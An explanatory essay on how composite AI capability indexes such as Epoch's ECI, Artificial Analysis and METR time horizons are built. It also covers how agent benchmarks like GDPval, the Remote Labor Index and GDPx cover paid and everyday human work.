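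Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities from all the available scores. This works because many models have scores on several of the same tests, which shows how much harder one test is than another. Each capability estimate comes with a 90% range. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

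Epoch AI adjusts the scores before the calculation. If random guessing would earn points, it rescales the results so that guessing scores zero. On a test with four options per question, a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 60%. Epoch AI also corrects for known errors in a benchmark. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of its Tier 1–3 problems. Assuming that models get no credit on the faulty problems, the highest achievable score was 57%, so a raw 40% becomes about 70%.

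A model also needs at least four scores to get a rating, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The *Methodology* page is stricter and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling, so a model with 20 scores, 17 of them above 90%, would not receive a rating. The rule is reasonable, because a score near the top or bottom of a test is little evidence of how capable a model is. A system built only for driving or for controlling a robot can't get an ECI either, since it would have no scores on these tests.

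### What the Epoch Capabilities Index contains

ECI began with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41, and the current list has 59. The table below sorts all 59 by what a model mainly has to do. The list gives only names, so the placement of a few less familiar benchmarks, such as DTBench and LMCA, is uncertain.

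| Type of task | Number | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Text: mathematics | 8 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 (two versions), FrontierMath Tier 4 (two versions), MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, GSM8K, ProofBench |
| Text: knowledge and science | 8 | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU, SimpleQA Verified, TriviaQA, ARC AI2, OpenBookQA, ScienceQA |
| Text: language, common sense and puzzles | 10 | SuperGLUE, BIG-Bench Hard, Adversarial NLI, HellaSwag, LAMBADA, PIQA, WinoGrande, SimpleBench, ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 |
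| Text: writing, long texts and other | 6 | Lech Mazur Writing, Fiction.liveBench, CL-bench, CL-bench Life, DTBench, LMCA |
| Text: short programs and technical designs | 4 | Aider Polyglot, CadEval, Surface Evolver Bench, WeirdML |
| Computer use: software, security and AI research | 10 | SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE, FrontierCode, MirrorCode, GSO, Terminal-Bench 2.0, PostTrainBench, Cybench, ExploitBench, METR Time Horizons |
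| Computer use: office and desktop work | 7 | OSWorld, OSWorld 2.0, The Agent Company, APEX-Agents, Remote Labor Index, GDPval, DeepResearchBench |
| Games | 4 | BALROG, Chess Puzzles, Earthborne Rangers, Mystery Game Puzzles |
| Vision | 2 | GeoBench, VPCT |
| Physical control | 0 | None |

Text accounts for 36 of the 59 benchmarks (61%) and computer use for another 29%. Only two are mainly about vision, although some others, such as Humanity's Last Exam and OSWorld, include images. Models usually receive ARC-AGI's grid puzzles as text, though the puzzles look visual to people. Counting them as vision would raise the vision total to four.

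*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, describes ECI's data as five clusters: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. None of these is vision, whereas vision made up most of the vision and language benchmarks that Ott and colleagues counted on Papers With Code.

The number 59 also overstates the variety. The four FrontierMath entries are two tests in two versions, and Epoch AI uses only the newer version for a model that has taken both. Most of the 14 benchmarks whose scores come from developers' reports are older, such as SuperGLUE and MMLU. LAMBADA, in which a model guesses the last word of a passage, was already in EFF's notebook in 2017. Leading models score so high on many of these benchmarks that the results barely affect a current model's rating. These benchmarks mainly connect today's models with earlier ones, so the tests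 that separate the newest models lean more towards coding agents and advanced mathematics than the table suggests.

Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These criteria are sensible but can conflict. Requiring wide use favours whatever developers already test, and they rarely test their language models on depth prediction or robot control. The index also leaves out benchmarks with chess-style ratings, such as WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages that models have built, because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

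Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Similarly, the index would rise only slightly if a general model improved at just one underrepresented task. For example, a new model might be far better than its predecessor at judging where objects are in a picture but the same at everything else. It would gain on VPCT, which tests simple physics in images, and perhaps on the OSWorld tests, but its other scores would stay about the same.

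Separate indexes for particular fields can reveal some of this unevenness. In Epoch AI's example, a model has a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, which means it does better on mathematics than its other scores would predict. Epoch AI publishes such indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but two tests would be a weak basis for a vision index. A single number may not be enough to sum up this many tests, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four ability scores instead.

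### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the tests in its index itself. Version 5.0 is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, with each category worth 25%. The table is based on Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model does | Items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
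| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Completes office assignments and produces files | 91 | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Automates workflows in business software | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about a long PDF | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carries out tasks by typing commands | 66 | 10% |
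| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific tasks by typing commands | 70 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt (hard subset) | Solves problems with numerical, symbolic or coded answers | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions and avoids inventing answers | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 1,000 | 10% |

Sorted the same way as the ECI benchmarks, five evaluations with 60% of the weight test computer use, and the other four, with 40%, test written answers. None is specifically for vision, games or physical control. Artificial Analysis describes the index as primarily text-based and in English. The company tests image inputs, speech and other languages separately, and readers can look up those results, but they don't affect the headline number.

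The equally weighted categories make the index look more balanced than it is. Terminal-Bench-Science is in the science category, but it requires many of the same skills as Terminal-Bench 4.0. Those two benchmarks and FrontierCode make up 40% of the index, and all three involve working with code or a command line, although the coding category is worth only 25%. A model that gets better at using a terminal could therefore gain in two categories.

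The weights also make some items count far more than others. Terminal-Bench 4.0 carries 10% of the index and has 66 tasks, so each task is worth about 0.15 points on a 100-point scale. One AA-Omniscience question adds about 0.003 points through the accuracy part of its score, which also carries 10% of the index. One terminal task therefore counts as much as about 45 factual questions. Artificial Analysis runs each terminal task three times, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't broaden the sample of 66 tasks.

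The index now relies much less on school-style questions. Its legacy evaluations include MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and two mathematics tests, which are now easy for many models. They also include two versions of τ-bench, in which a model handles requests from a simulated customer. None of the nine current evaluations tests that kind of conversation, so the newer version covers more realistic work in some respects and less in others. Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular professions.

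### Arena and METR

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has no fixed tasks to sort, and its users vote without knowing which two models they are comparing. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the top models from Anthropic and DeepSeek had ratings of 1,503 and 1,424. On the usual Elo scale, a model's chance of winning a vote against another is 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400)), so with a 79-point difference voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 61% of the time. The top four companies were within 25 points of each other, so the best of them would win at most about 54% of votes against the fourth.

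Arena's ratings can reflect qualities that are hard to score, such as tone and clarity, and its users make requests that benchmark designers might not think of. The ratings are much worse at reflecting errors that users can't spot. Stanford HAI notes that users' preferences may not match correctness and may depend on an answer's length or style. It also describes an analysis which found that training on Arena-style data can improve results on similar evaluations, so a model's higher rating may come partly from its developer adapting it to what voters like. Arena runs a separate leaderboard for vision.

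METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reports a length of time instead of a score. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a 214-minute horizon doesn't mean that the model can do half of all jobs that take a person that long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

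When Epoch AI launched ECI, it found that a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon. This makes the ECI scale easier to interpret, but it is weaker evidence that two independent measures agree, because METR Time Horizons is one of ECI's 59 benchmarks and many of the others also test programming.

### What would change each number

The table gives the likely effect on each measure if a new version of a model differs from the previous one in only one ability, judging by the tasks the measure contains.

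| Change in the model | ECI | Artificial Analysis v5.0 | Arena text rating | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better at command-line work | Rises | Rises clearly | Little change | Rises |
| Can no longer interpret images | Falls slightly | Little or no change | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Much worse in Arabic | Little or no change | No change | Falls slightly | No change |
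| Stops asking about unclear requests | Little change | Little change | May fall | Little change |
| Learns to control a robot arm | No change | No change | No change | No change |

A developer that wanted to raise its headline numbers would have a strong reason to work on the first row and very little reason to work on the others. The indexes may therefore influence which abilities improve, as well as measure them. Arena is the only one of the four whose score would likely drop if a model lost its Arabic, and the effect would depend on how many voters write in the language.

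Comparing these measures also can't reveal what they all omit. *Frontier Lag* mainly rated models with ECI, then repeated part of its analysis with the Artificial Analysis index for the 55% of its 18,574 papers where that was possible. The results for its first two hypotheses pointed in the same direction. This is good evidence that those findings don't depend on one company's choice of text and coding tests, but it provides no evidence about vision or physical control, because a model's ability at those tasks would barely affect its rating on either index.

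## How much of human work do agent benchmarks reach?

Most tests in today's composite indexes involve text or a computer, and many are agent benchmarks, in which a model acts through tools over many steps. Their makers often present them as tests of real work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, against O*NET and found that they touch most kinds of work activity but focus heavily on programming.

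The study included only benchmarks that place an agent in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and have at least some tasks that correspond to real work. MMLU's law questions therefore don't count. Wang and colleagues note that many kinds of work neglected by agent benchmarks already have single-step tests.

### How the mapping works

Wang and colleagues built two lists from O*NET. The domain list groups tasks by job, with 23 job families, such as Management and Legal, divided into occupations and then tasks. The skill list covers what workers do. It has O*NET's 41 generalized work activities, such as "Getting Information", under four headings: information input, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output. (O*NET uses the word "skills" for something else, such as active learning.)

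A path is a route down one of the lists, such as the one from information input, through looking for job-related information, to "Getting Information". Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the text of each task together with the lists and asked it to name every path the task involves. It found no domain for 8.0% of tasks and no skill for 3.7%. For both domains and skills, it named a path that doesn't exist for another 0.8% of tasks.

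Coverage has the same meaning as before, with paths in place of tasks:

coverage = different paths marked by at least one task / all paths in the list

Suppose a list has ten activities and a benchmark has three tasks.

| Task | Activities it marks |
|---|---|
| Check the categories in a company's expense records | Getting information, analysing data, working with computers |
| Fix a bug in a program | Working with computers, solving problems |
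| Look up a supplier's opening hours | Getting information |

The six marks fall on four of the ten activities, so coverage is 40%. Adding 1,000 more bug fixes would not change that, but adding one task in which the agent schedules a meeting would raise coverage to 50% if scheduling is on the list.

Wang and colleagues mapped 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks (14%), drawing them from each benchmark in batches of five until new batches added little coverage. Such sampling is sensible for a benchmark like WebShop, whose 12,251 tasks all involve shopping on a website. They reshuffled the sampled tasks 500 times and found that the stopping point was stable, but reshuffling them can't show whether the unsampled tasks contained something rare.

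People then checked a sample of GPT-5's mappings and agreed with 90.9% of the domains and 89.3% of the skills. The paper's main text describes 90 examples and two annotators, but its appendix describes 20 examples from each benchmark, three annotators, and agreement of 92% and 93%. The annotators graded paths that GPT-5 had already chosen, which probably produces more agreement than having them map the tasks themselves. Many disagreements came from vague tasks, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media work or to computing.

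### What the benchmarks reach

Together, the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families in the domain list (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 activities in the skill list (85.4%). Coverage at a finer level, such as individual occupations, would probably be much lower.

The table converts the published percentages for some of the benchmarks into counts.

| Benchmark | Tasks in the study | Tasks mapped | Job families (of 23) | Activities (of 41) |
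|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, professional assignments | 220 | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| TheAgentCompany, office work in a simulated company | 175 | 175 | 7 | 23 |
| GAIA, questions for a general assistant | 466 | 300 | 11 | 11 |
| Sotopia, social role-play | 3,860 | 300 | 9 | 19 |
| SWE-bench, software repair | 2,294 | 300 | 3 | 7 |
| WebShop, online shopping | 12,251 | 300 | 2 | 5 |
| Remote Labor Index, freelance projects | 9 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
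| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 10,288 | 13 | 35 |

Nine freelance projects cover as many activities as 300 software repairs because coverage depends on the variety of tasks, not their number. This makes it useful for finding gaps, but it doesn't measure how thoroughly a benchmark tests the activities it reaches. Three benchmarks not in the table have skill percentages that appear to be out of 9 instead of 41. TravelPlanner's 44.4%, for example, is 4 of 9, so it seems to refer to the nine broader groups in the skill list and can't be compared with percentages out of 41.

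The tasks are spread much less evenly than the coverage figures suggest. According to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, the paper's charts show 8,622 benchmark examples in computer and mathematical work. Wang and colleagues give a total of 19,179 examples, more than the 10,288 tasks they mapped, most likely because they counted a task once for every job family it covers. If so, 45% of those counts are in computer and mathematical work.

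Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples, although 88% of its tasks are digital. Legal work is 70% digital and accounts for 0.3%, or about 60 examples. Architecture and engineering is 71% digital and accounts for 0.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute these low shares to designers favouring work with instructions that are easy to write and results that are easy to check.

The digital shares may overstate how much work an agent could attempt. A language model labelled each O*NET task either "digital" or "physical", with no option for work that consists mainly of dealing with people. It may well have labelled calming an angry employee as digital, since that isn't manual labour, but an agent at a computer can't necessarily do it. Management is still underrepresented, but an agent could probably attempt less than 88% of it.

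The benchmarks also cover skills unevenly. The Decoder reports 6,840 examples for "Working with Computers" and none for guiding subordinates or developing teams. Wang and colleagues write that "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers" together account for less than 5% of US employment, although their separate figures, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%.

Wang and colleagues calculated that statistic by multiplying each occupation's employment by the importance of the activity in that occupation, then comparing activities, so it doesn't mean that only one worker in twenty looks for information or uses a computer. If all 41 activities had equal shares of the total, any two would together have 4.9%. Looking for information and using a computer are therefore about as important as average activities, and the main finding is that they get far more than an average share of the tests.

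### Checking the 7.6% figure

Wang and colleagues write that computer and mathematical work accounts for 7.6% of US employment, and their project website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, says the other 92.4% of employment is outside this category. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts the computer and mathematical share at 3.4%, less than half of Wang and colleagues' figure, with 5,260,110 such jobs out of 155,495,730 in May 2025.

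This survey counts full-time and part-time employees but excludes the self-employed, household workers and most of agriculture. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by major occupational group* includes these groups (see *Projected employment size, by occupational group* from NCSES, the US statistics agency for science and engineering). It lists 5.4 million computer and mathematical jobs out of 170 million in 2024, or 3.2%. The choice of survey therefore makes little difference.

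The Decoder reads 5.2 million computing workers from the paper's chart, so that count isn't the problem. For 5.2 million to be 7.6%, the total would have to be about 68 million, well under half of US employment. The total may include only digital work, since Wang and colleagues also weighted employment by the digital share of each occupation's tasks. The 7.6% doesn't seem to be a share of pay, because multiplying jobs by average wages gives the computing group about 5.8% of the total.

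The lower figure strengthens the paper's argument, because it means the benchmarks overrepresent computing even more than the paper claims. Programming is only part of the computing group, which also includes 717,190 people who help users with their computers, as well as actuaries and statisticians. Software and web developers, programmers and testers hold 2.15 million jobs, or 1.4% of the total. Management has 7.2% of jobs and, by the same multiplication, about 15% of wages.

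A benchmark can reasonably be weighted by something other than employment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that software can speed up other work, so an agent that programs well may help an accountant or an engineer. But programming tests would leave out much of what is specific to those jobs, such as knowing which rule applies to an unusual expense.

### What it means to reach a category

A category counts as reached as soon as one task is mapped to it, so coverage is sensitive to mapping errors. If GPT-5 mapped the skills of about 11% of the 10,288 tasks wrongly, around 1,100 tasks have errors. Some of these errors leave out a category, but others add a wrong one, and a single wrong addition can make an unreached category count as reached. The same errors would hardly change the finding that computing dominates, so the concentration results are more reliable than the coverage figures of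 56.5% and 85.4%.

A task can also count toward several categories at once. More than three quarters count toward at least two job families, and 32.6% count toward four or more skills. A task in which an agent must email a colleague for a missing figure may count toward "Communicating with Supervisors, Peers, or Subordinates", although its score depends on the figure. Even when the category is correct, a single score for the whole task doesn't show whether the agent handled the conversation well.

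Some benchmarks contributed very few tasks. The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects, but only ten are public, and the nine it contributed are weak evidence of its range. Coverage of physical work comes mainly from two benchmarks, one with household activities and one set in workplaces such as factories. Wang and colleagues left out most robotics tests because their goals are images or their instructions are simple commands like "pick up trash", and they advise caution about their findings on physical work. Many of the 41 activities can also be done with or without a computer, so a digital test can count as covering an activity that workers mostly do by hand.

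Wang and colleagues also tried to measure how hard the tasks are. They had a language model group low-level actions, such as clicks, from recordings of agents at work into meaningful steps. A task's complexity is its number of steps, and an agent's autonomy is the highest complexity at which it still succeeds often enough, say 80% of the time. Success fell sharply as complexity rose, even in software. Most domains had few or no tasks with more than six steps, so the recordings contain little evidence about long assignments outside computing, business and office work.

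This scale is fairly rough. In the paper's examples, trying to find instructions in a file ranks at level 8, while writing functions to load and prepare three datasets ranks at level 4. The count seems to depend partly on how long an agent searched, as well as on what the task required. However, when Wang and colleagues asked a language model to compare tasks at neighbouring levels, it judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of comparisons. Under the definition of autonomy, an agent that succeeds 85% of the time at level 3, 60% at level 4 and 81% at level 5 gets an autonomy of 5, even though it is unreliable at level 4.

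### A bank's mapping

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), a paper from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, gives a very different coverage figure for the same 41 activities. Hudson assigned 452 public benchmarks to the activities by hand, and only 24 activities (59%) had any benchmark. The other 17 are mainly physical and managerial, including operating vehicles, coaching, staffing, and resolving conflicts.

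Hudson had ten times as many benchmarks as Wang and colleagues but reached eleven fewer activities. The two studies chose benchmarks differently, and Hudson's include no robots because the scores come from public reports on language models. Hudson also assigned each benchmark as a whole, according to the work it mainly tests, while Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 list everything each task involved. A benchmark with one task about training a new employee could therefore count toward teaching in Wang and colleagues' mapping but not in Hudson's. Neither figure is simply the true coverage of the 41 activities.

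Hudson's rule is still loose in places. The 21 benchmarks under "Assisting and Caring for Others" reasonably include HealthBench, a test of health conversations, but they also include MMLU and a machine translation test, and a model can do well on both without helping anyone. The assignments are also very uneven, with "Processing Information" and "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" each having over 300 of the 452 benchmarks. The average benchmark appears under about four activities.

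Hudson uses the mapping to help a bank decide which models to examine more closely. Hudson rates models on each activity by comparing their benchmark scores head to head. A benchmark counts for more if it separates the leading models and many recent models have reported scores on it. Hudson then averages the activity ratings to score models on 38 areas of banking.

An average score can hide activities that no benchmark covers. Hudson links sales to three activities: building relationships, selling or influencing, and resolving conflicts and negotiating. No benchmark covers the third, so a model's sales score doesn't measure negotiation. An area gets no score if none of its activities has a benchmark, which is more helpful than an estimate based on something else. Hudson presents the scores as a first screen and recommends that a bank build its own test for each use before choosing a model.

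### Benchmarks of economic value

Some benchmarks base their tasks on paid work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) compared three of them for Epoch AI in February: GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. In one, the agent has to determine whether a data breach exposed personal data under European privacy law, using folders that also contain documents about another client.

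| | APEX-Agents | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 2 hours | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Material the agent receives | Much more than it needs | Only what it needs | Only what it needs |
| Who grades | An AI model with a checklist | Experts comparing it with human work | Experts comparing it with human work |
| Top score, February 2026 | 30% | 74% | 4% |

The scores aren't on a common scale. GDPval's 74% is the share of comparisons in which experts preferred the AI's work or called it a tie, while APEX-Agents checks answers against a list of facts. The hours people take also don't reliably show how difficult or valuable the work is. Brand and Burnham suggest that projects in the Remote Labor Index take people so long partly because multimedia work involves many fiddly details. They also suggest that two hours of an experienced lawyer's time could cost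 more than the index's average project, which cost the client $600.

All three benchmarks give the agent one set of instructions and grade one set of results, so even the tests closest to paid work leave out clarification and revision, as the language suites do. The tasks also don't require the agent to consider a company's wider policies and priorities. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they argue that high scores would not mean AI could do whole jobs. People would delegate more and spend more time planning and checking, as programmers have begun to do.

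Their argument matters more now that scores are high. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% on APEX-Agents; the best score in February was 30%. Some of the gain may come from better harnesses. Brand and Burnham suspected that the original harness, which gave models 79 tools to manage themselves, was holding them back.

New benchmarks are also starting to fill the legal gap. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* includes Harvey LAB, which scores finished documents such as memos on 1,749 tasks that lawyers wrote in 24 practice areas. It isn't among the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues mapped, and even 300 of its tasks would be several times the 60 or so legal examples in their study. The top score is 27.4%, which leaves plenty of room to separate models.

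Management has no obvious equivalent benchmark, perhaps because much of the work doesn't produce a document to grade. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that most benchmarks still test fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing bugs and writing reports. Epoch AI's polling similarly suggests that people who use AI for work still mostly give it only part of a task.

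## How are task lists drawn from work and daily life?

The O*NET studies took existing benchmarks and checked which kinds of work they cover. Some designers instead start from a record of what people do, choose activities from it, and then write the tests. The result depends on which activities qualify for the list and how much each one counts towards the score.

### GDPval's 44 occupations

OpenAI built GDPval to test models on work that matters to the US economy. The benchmark covers 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). To choose them, the researchers began with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, health care and government. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages.

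GPT-4o labeled each of an occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not. An occupation counted as mostly digital if its digital tasks had at least 60% of the total weight. A task's weight is the average of its O*NET ratings for frequency, importance and relevance, each divided by the highest possible rating.

Suppose a job has two tasks. Writing reports scores 7 out of 7 for frequency, 4 out of 5 for importance and 90 out of 100 for relevance, so its weight is (1 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.90. Inspecting buildings scores 2, 3 and 70 on the same scales, so its weight is 0.53. Writing reports is the only digital task, but it has 0.90 / 1.43 = 63% of the total weight, so the job qualifies.

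A qualifying job can therefore include much work that GDPval does not test. One nursing professional who took part praised the tasks for demanding close listening to the physician, clinical accuracy and professional formatting. These demands fit a nurse's paperwork but leave out much of the work of a ward shift.

Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total, but these are only 5% of the 831 occupations for which Patwardhan and colleagues had wage data. Ranking by total wages favours occupations that are large or well paid. Despite the benchmark's name, GDP only determines which sectors are included. Every occupation has 30 tasks in the full set, so a sector just over the 5% threshold gets about as many tasks as the largest one.

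### How professionals wrote and graded the tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with at least four years in their occupation (the average was 14) and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work a professional produced for it. The writers matched their requests to O*NET tasks so that an occupation's 30 tasks would test more than one part of the job.

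An OpenAI model screened each task for problems, such as being too simple, and then at least three people reviewed it. One reviewer worked in the task's occupation and checked that a colleague could complete the task with the material provided. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation. These cover 208 of 1,470 O*NET tasks (the 1,470 are presumably those of the 44 occupations), or 14%, and 26 of the 41 generalized activities. In a separate mapping of the same 220 tasks, Wang and colleagues found 24 activities.

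The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties the professional's. Another expert from the occupation makes each comparison without knowing which work is which, and this takes over an hour. Each model attempted each published task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had picked winners at random. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, but an average over 1,980 verdicts is much more reliable.

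A score of 50% is also not quite parity, because ties count in the model's favour. If experts called a tie in a fifth of comparisons and split the rest evenly, the model would score 60% for work no better than the professionals'.

The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. The 74% that Brand and Burnham reported for February 2026 is well above parity unless ties are very common. The tasks cover only the digital part of these occupations, so a 74% score doesn't mean that a model can do 74% of the work in them.

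Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time such scores would save. In one of their scenarios, a professional gives the task to a model, checks the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

On the published tasks, a professional takes 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to check a model's output. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If the professional redoes the other 61% of tasks, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the professional would have lost time. A model with a 74% win rate would cut the total to about 219 minutes if the other figures stayed the same.

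The estimate leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes. When experts re-examined GPT-5's work that had lost its comparison, they rated about 3% of it as catastrophic, which includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. They most often rated the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and a win rate counts acceptable and catastrophic work equally as losses.

### Paid freelance projects

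*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of remote work built at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, draws its tasks from freelance projects. A freelancer has already done each project remotely and a client has paid for it, so nobody has to estimate whether the work is digital or valuable.

The price is also a check on the hours. The average freelance project pays $600 for 29 hours of work, or about $21 an hour. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the average published GDPval task takes 404 minutes and is worth $361, or about $54 an hour, but they based the dollar figure on median wages, not an actual sale. Weighting by hours would make a freelance project count over four times as much as a GDPval task, while weighting by money would make it count less than twice as much.

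Task lists drawn from freelance markets mostly leave out work that companies keep for their own staff. Clients are more likely to post a self-contained job, such as an animation, than one that depends on knowing the company, and small jobs may not be worth posting.

### Context that the worker has to find

GDPval's reviewers checked that the material was complete, so a model never has to find out what is missing. To test how much this helps, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find certain data in the reference files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

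The research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx in November 2026, partly in response to this weakness. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a GDPx finance task based on a mock deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The model has to find the facts it needs among about 2,000 files, with a default time limit of eight hours. Almost every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks at launch.

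Missing context can't be blamed for all of those zeros. The finance and legal tasks are also very difficult, and by default they give no partial credit, so a model that found nearly all the right files could still score zero. The GDPval experiment is smaller but gives clearer evidence, because only the prompt changed.

People find context by asking colleagues as well as by searching files. A junior employee, for example, can ask which of two spreadsheets is current. GDPval excludes tasks that need communication between people or depend on a lot of unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or personal data. These exclusions make the tasks easier to share and grade, but they probably leave out much of what makes an experienced employee hard to replace.

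### Fields chosen for expected revenue

GDPx also differs from GDPval in the work it covers. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* lists 206 tasks from 14 specialist companies. The eleven fields are chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, AI alignment, and recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI). The designers deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

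Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that sampling by share of GDP or by O*NET occupation is a mistake, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors that can earn a high return on the most capable models, not from the economy as a whole. A later post by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, adds that many tasks already can't justify the price of a leading model, and concludes that anyone tracking the best models should test them where they will make the most difference.

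The conclusion is reasonable for that purpose, because a buyer learns very little from a leading model's score on a routine form if nobody would pay for the model to fill it in. But GDPval is meant to measure how much economically valuable work models can do, so it matters a lot whether they can handle the routine form. A benchmark that omits government and insurance can't measure that, however good its tasks are.

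The argument also depends on a forecast that GDPx can't test. If models unexpectedly became very useful to insurers, the score would not change, because GDPx has no insurance tasks. A list based on GDP or occupations is more likely to capture such a development. The forecast also favours the AI industry's own work, since software engineering, chip design, alignment and recursive self-improvement all contribute to building AI systems. That work may well be the most valuable, but the list is not a cross-section of valuable work.

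Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 12%. By 26 November, Kan and colleagues had reported 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2. Because these scores are low, the benchmark has room to distinguish future models, which GDPval may soon be unable to do. The scores are low partly by design, since Kan and colleagues write about the expertise needed to make tasks that models solve less than 20% of the time. As with Humanity's Last Exam, they are therefore poor evidence of how models do on ordinary work in the same fields.

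### Everyday tasks outside work

Unpaid work at home doesn't count towards GDP, so a task list that starts from GDP or wages leaves it out. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI released *LifeVal*, a benchmark for this part of life, with examples such as finding childcare, managing money and dealing with government paperwork.

OpenAI began with two time-use datasets, the American Time Use Survey and the Multinational Time Use Study. In the American survey, people tell an interviewer what they did over 24 hours, where they were and who was with them (Rinderknecht and Pastoor, 2026, *Studying Americans' Social Lives Using IPUMS ATUS Data*). OpenAI set aside activities such as sleeping and eating, which an AI can't help with. It then asked 3,995 people, chosen to represent the population, how much they would want an assistant's help with various tasks.

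The survey corrects a weakness of time diaries. A family that spends two hours once a year applying for food assistance averages about 20 seconds a day on the application. The average American adult spends 1 hour and 57 minutes a day on housework, according to Pew Research Center's *How Do U.S. Men and Women Spend Their Time?* A list that ranked activities by time would probably drop the application, although a mistake on it could matter far more to the family than a badly swept floor.

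About 100 users wrote the tasks they wanted an AI to do, the personal details they would give it, and a list of criteria for grading the answer (a rubric). Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that OpenAI required evidence that these users knew what a right answer looked like. For example, someone who proposed a financial planning task should have worked with a financial adviser for several years.

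This requirement makes the rubrics more trustworthy, but it changes whose requests the benchmark contains. A person who has had a financial adviser for years probably writes a clearer and more detailed request than someone who has never made a budget, though the second person may need the assistant more. Although the 3,995 respondents represent the population, the 100 writers may not.

Miller and Tang derived their six capabilities from records of what people already do with AI. Such records underrepresent tasks that models do badly, because people give up on them. A survey that asks people what they want AI to do can include these tasks, but only if respondents can imagine an AI doing them.

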